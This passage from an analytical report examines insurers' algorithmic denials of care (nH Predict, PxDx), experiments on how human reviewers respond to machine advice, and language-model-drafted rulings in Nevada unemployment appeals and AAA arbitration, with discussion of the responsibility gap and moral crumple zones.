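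UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff, based partly on how often reviewers already denied the service. In early tests, reviewers worked faster and denied more. The minutes of a company committee attributed the extra denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". That may be true, and a denial based on real evidence can be correct. But software that is better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve would increase denials even if everything it found was accurate. To check for this, the committee would have needed to know how often the model also found missed evidence in the patient's favour.

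Insurers could get similar results with little or no software. At Humana, another large insurer, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022. In training sessions, Humana had stressed the cost of these hospitals to its reviewers and suggested ways to explain denials. The Senate staff found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. CVS, a third insurer, kept its denial rate for post-acute care fairly stable but required authorization for 57.5 percent more requests. CVS also tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many admissions.

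The money at stake explains the interest. Under traditional Medicare, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home. The report calls its data "troubling regardless" of whether software or people made the decisions. This seems right, because a patient wrongly sent home is no better off if the decision came from a well-trained reviewer rather than an algorithm.

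### What happened when patients appealed

More recent figures come from the Inspector General of the federal health department, who examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. They cover about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026). The table's figures for all 19 insurers are from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organization. naviHealth's rates for the two kinds of hospital appear in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, by Becker's, a trade publication.

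| Type of facility | Requests denied, all 19 insurers | Requests denied by naviHealth | Denials that patients appealed | Appealed denials that insurers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 73% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 68% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 14% | 18% | 95% |

naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97 percent of them.

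If UnitedHealth's filing is accurate, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier. The company also says it doesn't use the program for the two kinds of hospital in the table, and the court has accepted this on the evidence so far. Yet naviHealth denied more requests than other reviewers there too. Its patients may have differed from other insurers' patients, but nH Predict can't easily explain the pattern. This weakens the claim that an algorithm drove the denials, but it also means that doctors working without the algorithm signed denials that were almost always overturned when challenged.

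### Why appealed cases may not represent the rest

Of every 10,000 requests for a nursing facility, insurers denied 1,200. Patients or their providers appealed 216 of those denials, and the insurers reversed about 205. Nobody appealed the other 984, so it is unknown how many were wrong. The share of all denials that were mistakes could be anywhere from 17 percent, if all 984 were correct, to 99 percent, if all 984 were wrong.

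People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and so are patients whose hospital or doctor does the paperwork for them, so a larger share of the unchallenged denials may be correct. Insurers also reverse denials for reasons other than a mistake. America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, replied that reversals often follow when a provider supplies information missing from the original request, according to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). In that case the patient may have needed the care all along, but the reviewer couldn't have known it from the file.

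KFF suggests another reason for the high reversal rate. If an insurer upholds its denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's star rating, a public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it simplest to grant them, even when the denial was right. That is hardly a defence, because the outcome would then depend on who appealed.

But many people with good cases never appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that appealing may be especially hard for seniors in cognitive decline, and that their relatives may be new to the system and in the middle of a family crisis. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. A family that can't wait may take the patient home or pay for the care itself. Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each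 reversal, which would show whether the original denial came from missing paperwork or bad judgement.

The same caution applies to the "90 percent error rate" that circulates online. The figure comes from the complaint in the Lokken case, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed nH Predict denials were reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If 10,000 people lost coverage, this would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 denials could be very different.

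According to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored in December 2022 whether machine learning could predict which patients would appeal denials of post-acute care, and which of those appeals would succeed. Staff could use such a model to catch weak denials before sending them, but they could also use it to concentrate denials on patients who were unlikely to appeal.

### A promise that doctors would decide

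In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the Lokken case because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs continue with a claim for breach of contract and a related claim that UnitedHealth had not dealt with them in good faith. Both depend on the "Evidence of Coverage", the document that sets out what a plan provides. Under it, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" were to make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation.

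Much will depend on what counts as a physician's decision. UnitedHealth describes the issue as whether it used the program "in place of" its medical directors. Any doctor's signature would be enough on the narrowest reading of that phrase. But a member who reads that physicians will decide her claim would reasonably expect one of them to consider her condition and be free to disagree with the person or program that recommended a denial. Some cases fall in between, such as when a doctor reads the whole file but receives it only because a coordinator had a target to meet.

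In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs much of the evidence on this point (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must produce documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers wanted it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also disclose how it evaluated and paid medical directors and coordinators, the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, and what its AI Review Board said about the program. For a sample of 300 class members, it must name the staff who helped decide to end coverage.

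Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, its rules or the data behind it, because she was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim. That is defensible when the dispute is about who made the decisions. But it means the plaintiffs can't check the estimates against patients' actual needs, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm. The case could end without anyone outside the company learning whether nH Predict tends to project stays that are too short.

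She left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, which the parties can argue later. They also disagree about damages. In August 2026, the plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve a class action. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

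### PxDx: a signature for a batch

Doctors' signatures are more directly at issue in Cigna's system, because the patients say its doctors had no time to decide anything. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and checks whether Cigna's rules accept the combination. If they don't, the claim can go into a batch for a doctor to deny. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, this let Cigna's doctors deny about one claim a second.

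Suppose a patient with diabetes has numb feet, and her doctor orders a nerve test. The office enters the code for diabetes but forgets the code for numbness, and the insurer's list doesn't pair the test with diabetes alone. A doctor at the insurer who opened her records would see the reason for the test within a minute or two, but one who signs off on 500 mismatches in eight or nine minutes would miss it. That doctor is only signing off on a medical judgement made by the person who wrote the insurer's list.

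Cigna has replied that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it applies after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The timing matters, because a patient who gets an unexpected bill for a blood test loses much less than one who has to leave a nursing facility before she can walk. But the patient with the blood test may still have to pay a bill that her insurance should have covered, and she may refuse the test next time. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, since Robodebt caused harm using only averaging.

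Cigna could also argue that some denials need no medical judgement. If a plan excludes a test for everyone, a doctor who studies the file will reach the same answer as the computer but take longer. That is a good reason to let software handle clear exclusions and to tell patients that it did, but not to attach a doctor's name, which suggests to the patient that someone with medical training has looked at her case. Some states now require a doctor to make denials based on medical necessity, and a doctor who signed a batch of them without reading the files would defeat the purpose of such a rule.

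If doctors properly reviewed each claim, some claims would no longer be worth denying. A doctor who spends one second on each claim gets through 3,600 in an hour. At ten minutes each, the same claims would take her 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. Suppose her time costs $150 an hour. Each review would then cost $25, so the insurer would lose money reviewing claims for a $20 test even if it denied them all, and would do better to pay them without review. Proper checks would also have made Robodebt too expensive.

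The small sums also make it hard for patients to sue one at a time. Patients filed the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023 (Albarazi, 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the dispute. Companies that oppose a class action usually argue that every member's case is different, which will be difficult for Cigna to argue if its doctors denied the claims together without looking at the differences.

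## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct the machine

The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna may show whether the insurers' doctors read the files, but not whether doctors who read them would have corrected the software's mistakes. Experiments can test this better, because researchers can control the machine's advice and compare people who see it with people who don't. Most of the experiments concern bail, hiring or loans, but the reviewer's job is much the same, since she reads a short file, sees a recommendation and decides.

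### Risk scores and bail

American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that estimates the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimate this risk. They built their own scoring model from the records of released defendants, about 30 percent of whom had broken the terms of their release. Given one defendant who broke the terms and one who didn't, the model scored the first as riskier 67 percent of the time, about as good as the tools courts use. Each participant read 25 profiles and earned more for accurate estimates, and some also saw the model's score.

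The people who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score did. More confident participants tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy had no relation to how accurate it was, which would make it hard for them to choose which scores to reject.

The model didn't use race, but participants could see it in the defendants' profiles, and they added a bias of their own. Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far it moved people's estimates, as a fraction of the gap between the score and estimates made without it. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40 percent, the score is 60 percent and people who see it estimate 50 percent, its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than the estimates made without it, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. An influence of 0.5 for a white defendant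 would become 0.63 for a Black one, raising the estimate in this example from 50 to 52.6 percent. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was Black.

These were laypeople in 2018, and judges may behave differently, for example by ignoring the score. Green and Chen describe the case of Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment. The assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back.

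### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested people who make such decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

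About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

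The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. With either model they mostly relied on their own judgement, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time even when the gap in grades was two points. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The advice still changed who the professionals chose. When they decided alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as showing algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. But the result for women suggests that frequent overriding gives little protection. A reviewer can disagree with the software in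 many cases while a consistent leaning in its recommendations still shifts her decisions on average.

The researchers also interviewed some participants and held workshops with them. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, participants put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

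### Equally qualified candidates

Americans in a similar experiment followed the machine much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three men to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth wasn't qualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

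| Simulated AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and only slightly resisted a severe one. People who rated the advice as poor also moved towards it when it recommended only non-white candidates for these jobs.

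Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. Their choices went against the usual stereotypes about 13 percent more often. This is weak evidence for bias training because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The advice in this experiment worked as a tiebreaker. The researchers had chosen résumés of nearly equal quality, so participants who followed the advice didn't reject a better candidate, and they were all paid the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will ignore evidence against a machine's recommendation. But many claims are close calls too. If two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether the railway worker needs her back operation, a recommendation to refuse it may decide the case, and nothing in her file would show that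 the software recommends refusal more often for people like her.

This probably explains much of the contrast with the European study. The applicants in that study differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had already stated which of these they cared about. People seem to act on their own view of a case when they have one and to rely more on the machine when they are undecided.

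### One button left to press

Some systems limit a reviewer's choices as well as advising her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. After watching a video, each person had seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as a change of course, or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. It never removed the correct action, but in the last emergency every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

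People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had less to do with causing it and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract reports that people's ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change with the number of actions, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

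Accuracy followed the same pattern. Cutting six actions to two brought no measurable improvement. Only people with one action did better, which was inevitable because the AI was always right and this design left them nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues conclude that it may make no sense to require a human overseer in such a system.

Participants given only one action could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. This doesn't show that they were careless, because the action was correct in nine out of ten emergencies and rejecting it solved nothing. But a claims reviewer whose screen offers only "confirm" might feel equally detached when the software is wrong. Feeling less responsible could also make her check less carefully, although the experiment didn't test this.

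### When review adds errors

Even a conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose software decides 1,000 yes-or-no claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, reverses half of the errors, and mistakenly reverses 5 percent of the 950 correct decisions. She has removed 25 errors and added 47 or 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 72. The same reviewer would improve a worse system:

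| | Software wrong in 50 of 1,000 | Software wrong in 200 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects (half) | 25 | 100 |
| Correct decisions she reverses (5%) | 47.5 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 72.5 | 140 |

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

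*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Equivalently, *c* / *w* must be greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*. When the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. In the example she is only 10 times as likely. When it is wrong 20 percent of the time, more than 4 times is enough. So as software improves, reviewers have to get better at telling wrong decisions from right ones just to avoid doing harm, and Green and Chen's participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was.

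The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether review is working. In the first column, the reviewer overrides the software about 72 times, which a regulator might take as a sign of good oversight, but about two thirds of those overrides are mistakes.

An agency can improve the result by choosing which decisions the reviewer sees. Suppose the software denies 300 of the 1,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 10. If the reviewer sees only the denials and is just as accurate as before, she corrects 20 of the wrongful denials and wrongly reverses 13 of the 260 correct ones. Total errors fall from 50 to 43 and wrongful denials from 40 to 20, but the insurer pays 13 more claims that it doesn't owe. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the agency weighs wrongful denials against wrongful approvals.

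These experiments assume that someone can say which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under European law is supposed to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and uses hiring as an example. If nobody has agreed what a fair shortlist looks like, it is hard to show that the machine unduly influenced the person who approved one. A jury's award for pain raises the same problem.

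### What a reviewer can add

The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that she may have information the software lacks. Dobbie and Yang describe the hope behind human oversight in bail and hiring as being that people will add private information and correct bad predictions. The payroll checks that Robodebt dropped worked this way.

Review can also work much better when reviewers have specific facts to look for. Suppose 40 of the software's 50 errors happen because it has no field for one kind of fact, such as whether a claimant has someone to look after her at home. A reviewer who checks for that fact, and otherwise leaves the decision alone, might correct 36 of the 40 and wrongly reverse five other decisions. The total would fall from 50 errors to 19. Asking reviewers to check for a specific fact is more useful than asking whether they agree with the software, and it is close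 to what the European professionals asked for.

There is also evidence that reviewers can reduce a machine's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who received a list of recommended candidates and could then search for others. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates whom recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without any recommendations scored 0.813. Recruiters made the fairest choices when they searched after working through the list, so the recommendations may have helped even though they were less fair than the recruiters. These recruiters could look beyond the software's suggestions, whereas participants in the résumé experiment had to choose from the five people they were shown.

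HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications in particular. That is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues found that people copied the machine in ambiguous cases. A reviewer's judgement adds something only if she has information or an argument of her own.

Human review can also be defended on grounds other than error rates. *Better Together* treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. But a reviewer can show a claimant empathy only by speaking to her or reading what she wrote. Just clicking to approve a decision shows no empathy and doesn't make the decision more accurate.

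### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Yiling Chen, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
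2. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these rules expect.
3. So the condition leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making it seem safe enough to adopt.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review and approve the plan.

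The second step is too strong as a general claim, since the recruiters did improve on the recommendations they received. But the argument still holds, because an agency can satisfy the rule without finding out whether its own reviewers help. In the example above, a rule that only required a human check would have allowed a process that raised errors by almost half. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are much more hopeful about oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but they also warn that a bad design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The Washington researchers reach a similar view of current policy in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

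In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) also worry that risk scores could shift public policy without democratic debate. A judge deciding on bail must weigh the risk of releasing someone against that person's liberty. If she sees a precise figure for the risk but none for the liberty, she may give risk more weight, although no legislature has told her to.

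Opponents of Green's view can reply that an imperfect reviewer is better than none, and that agencies will use these systems anyway. The first point is right for a system as inaccurate as Robodebt, but for an accurate system it can't be judged without figures that the agency would have to collect, as Green wants it to.

### Ways to make review work

A reviewer can record her own decision before she sees the software's. This prevents the recommendation from influencing her first reading, and it shows where the two disagree. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer is wrong in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 5 cases and disagree in about 140. If a second reviewer studies those 140 and gets 80 percent of them right, 28 errors remain. With the 5 shared errors, the total is 33, fewer than either the software or the first reviewer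 made. The benefit shrinks if people and software get the same hard cases wrong. The agency also has to pay for a full reading of every file.

Experiments on changing how people receive advice have had mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting a risk score and structuring people's use of it, for both bail and loans. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate. But in every version, people couldn't judge how accurate the score was, didn't rely on it more when it was better, and responded to it with racial bias. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, mentions "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think about a recommendation before relying on it. The bail and loan results suggest that an agency should test how such features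 affect bias as well as accuracy.

Many organizations ask reviewers to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software, which makes agreeing the easier choice. Requiring written reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree would remove that incentive and give claimants something specific to challenge. But reasons don't guarantee a good decision. Faas and colleagues asked their participants to explain every choice, and people gave sensible explanations but still found the task hard. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote reasons that never mentioned the facts about the defendant that seem to have swayed them. Everyone in these two experiments had to give reasons, so neither shows how much difference the requirement makes.

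Reviewers also need enough time to find what the software missed. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit to resemble real résumé screening, but they gave everyone the same limit, so it is unclear whether ten minutes would have made people more independent. More time would have helped little in choosing between equally good candidates, but it should help more when a surgeon's letter on page 40 contradicts the recommendation. A minimum time per case would rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, although a reviewer could still leave a file open while doing something else.

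Agencies tend to audit the cases where a reviewer overrode the software, because those look unusual. In the example with 50 errors, such an audit would miss the 25 that she let through, which are scattered among the 927 or so cases where she agreed with the software. A random sample of 200 agreements would contain about five of them. An agency could also mix test files with known answers into her caseload, some with wrong recommendations and some with correct ones, to estimate how often she reverses each. It would need many files with correct recommendations, because she helps if she reverses 2 percent of correct recommendations but does harm if she reverses 5 percent, and those rates differ by only three files in 100.

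Audits are even more important for detecting bias. A participant in the résumé experiment could not recognize a pattern of bias from one moderately biased recommendation. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many decisions and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring final decisions for bias, including overrides, because the professionals in their study overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

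None of this helps if the reviewer can't change the result, as Australia's aged-care assessors can't. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. But a reviewer who can correct the software can also overrule it when it is right, as many of the European professionals did at their own expense. They had formal permission to disagree and no manager watching, yet they said in interviews that they would not challenge their employer's guidelines. Reviewers have even less freedom to overrule the software if they risk discipline for missing a target based on its estimates, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did.

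## Rulings drafted by a language model and signed by a person

UnitedHealth and Cigna say their doctors make the decisions and software only helps. In two newer systems, a language model drafts the whole ruling, including the reasons, and a person corrects and signs it. Nevada's employment department developed one with Google for appeals over unemployment benefits. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court, offers the other for construction disputes. Both organizations promise that a person always makes the final decision. A sufficiently accurate model would make that person unnecessary if her only job were to catch mistakes, but philosophers and lawyers have given other reasons for wanting a person to decide. These two systems are a good way to test those reasons.

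### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Someone denied unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence from all sides by video. Without AI, the referee then looks up the law and writes a decision within 30 days.

Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a system that Nevada's unemployment department planned to use for appeals. The system searches a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, then gives the relevant passages to a Google language model along with the hearing transcript and case documents. The model recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and drafts the decision. A referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could help engineers find faults, but it also gives the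 referee a reason to agree, because she can avoid it by signing the draft unchanged.

In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or didn't use all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both problems had been fixed. The contract required nine out of ten of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals.

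In 2024, referees spent an average of three hours on a ruling, The Nevada Independent reported, while the model could draft one in five minutes. The department later estimated that human review would add 10 to 30 minutes. Even at 35 minutes in total, drafting and review would save about 80 percent of the average time, but the simplest rulings take a referee only 10 minutes to write.

Whether 30 minutes is enough depends on the hearing. A five-hour hearing might produce a 45,000-word transcript, which takes about three hours to read, so a referee could read only a sixth of it in 30 minutes. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, put the review at three to five minutes in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). He pointed out that referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for. That gives them an advantage over a doctor who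 has only a file, but a referee can't reliably identify from memory which of forty exhibits the draft left out.

Public claims about the tool's performance conflict. In 2025, Stanfield said it was already in use and four times faster than the old process. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed that the tool cut turnaround time by up to 75 percent. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported a 30-fold increase in review speed and 99.99 percent accuracy. Yet in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch the tool, because it had been less accurate than the department wanted. The department had spent about $1.1 million of the $2.6 million total price.

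The department has since begun using the technology in appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). None of these accounts reports how many rulings the model has drafted or how many the referees corrected. The smaller backlog isn't good evidence that the tool works either. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024, before the tool launched, that the department had already reduced the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to under 5,000.

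### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the two sides agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. The AAA opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes between two parties in November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It takes only disputes that can be decided on documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its website set out the process:

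1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. Either party can object, for example because of bias.
4. The AI summarizes the whole case, and the parties comment. The arbitrator edits its summaries of the key issues and can give feedback on its analysis of them.
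5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and legal fees. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

The arbitrator gets involved earlier than Nevada's referee. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), she confirms the structure before the AI writes its legal analysis, so she can add an issue it missed. However, the software chooses the person who will check its work, which is odd. If it favoured arbitrators who finish quickly, it would tend to choose those who change little.

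The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 past awards. One of the AAA's officers, quoted by Mayer Brown (2025), said the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page says that the tool does not decide cases on its own. Under the rules, the parties consent to its making a "preliminary decision". These statements are compatible, but someone who reads only the web page might expect the human arbitrator to start without a draft decision.

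Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. So the AAA's early claims of 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and at least 35 percent lower costs came from testing rather than finished cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a more ambitious AAA estimate, a cut from 60–75 days to 30–45. If both sides used all the time the rules allow, a case without a counterclaim would take at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, so meeting that estimate depends on people submitting early.

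### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets those conditions, because its makers can't predict everything it will do and its operators can't control it in detail.

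In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

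Suppose a hotel cleaner in Nevada quits because the chemicals at work make her ill. She submits a doctor's letter, but the model drafts a denial that leaves it out, and the referee signs it. The department is to blame even though nobody foresaw this particular mistake, because it knew that the tool had overlooked documents in tests and had accepted a contract that allowed one wrong decision in ten. In the same way, a quarry owner who blasts rock beside a road is to blame for taking the risk, even though he doesn't know which car a stone will hit.

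The responsibility gap is much narrower here than Matthias suggests, because it covers only errors that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and careful testing leaves fewer of those.

The law can also make an institution pay without finding anyone at fault. Nevada could repay the cleaner's benefits and compensate her for the delay whether or not a person had signed the ruling. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a moral counterpart to this for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. It argues that whoever sets an agent's task can be answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. This is a strong reply to the claim that only a human decider can prevent a responsibility gap.

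But an institution can refuse liability. Under the arbitration rules, parties agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case, and that they won't call either to testify about it. Judges and ordinary arbitrators have similar protection, mainly so that they can decide without fear of being sued by the loser. That reason doesn't apply to software, which can't be intimidated. The AAA could accept liability for faults in its software without making its arbitrators less independent.

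### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over in an emergency.

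Nevada's referees could end up in a similar position. If 100 of the 1,000 drafts a referee reviews are wrong and she catches 80, she still signs 20 wrong rulings. Each has her name on it, although the department chose the software and decides how many cases she must finish. Someone who read only the cleaner's file would see a doctor's letter and conclude that the referee had ignored it.

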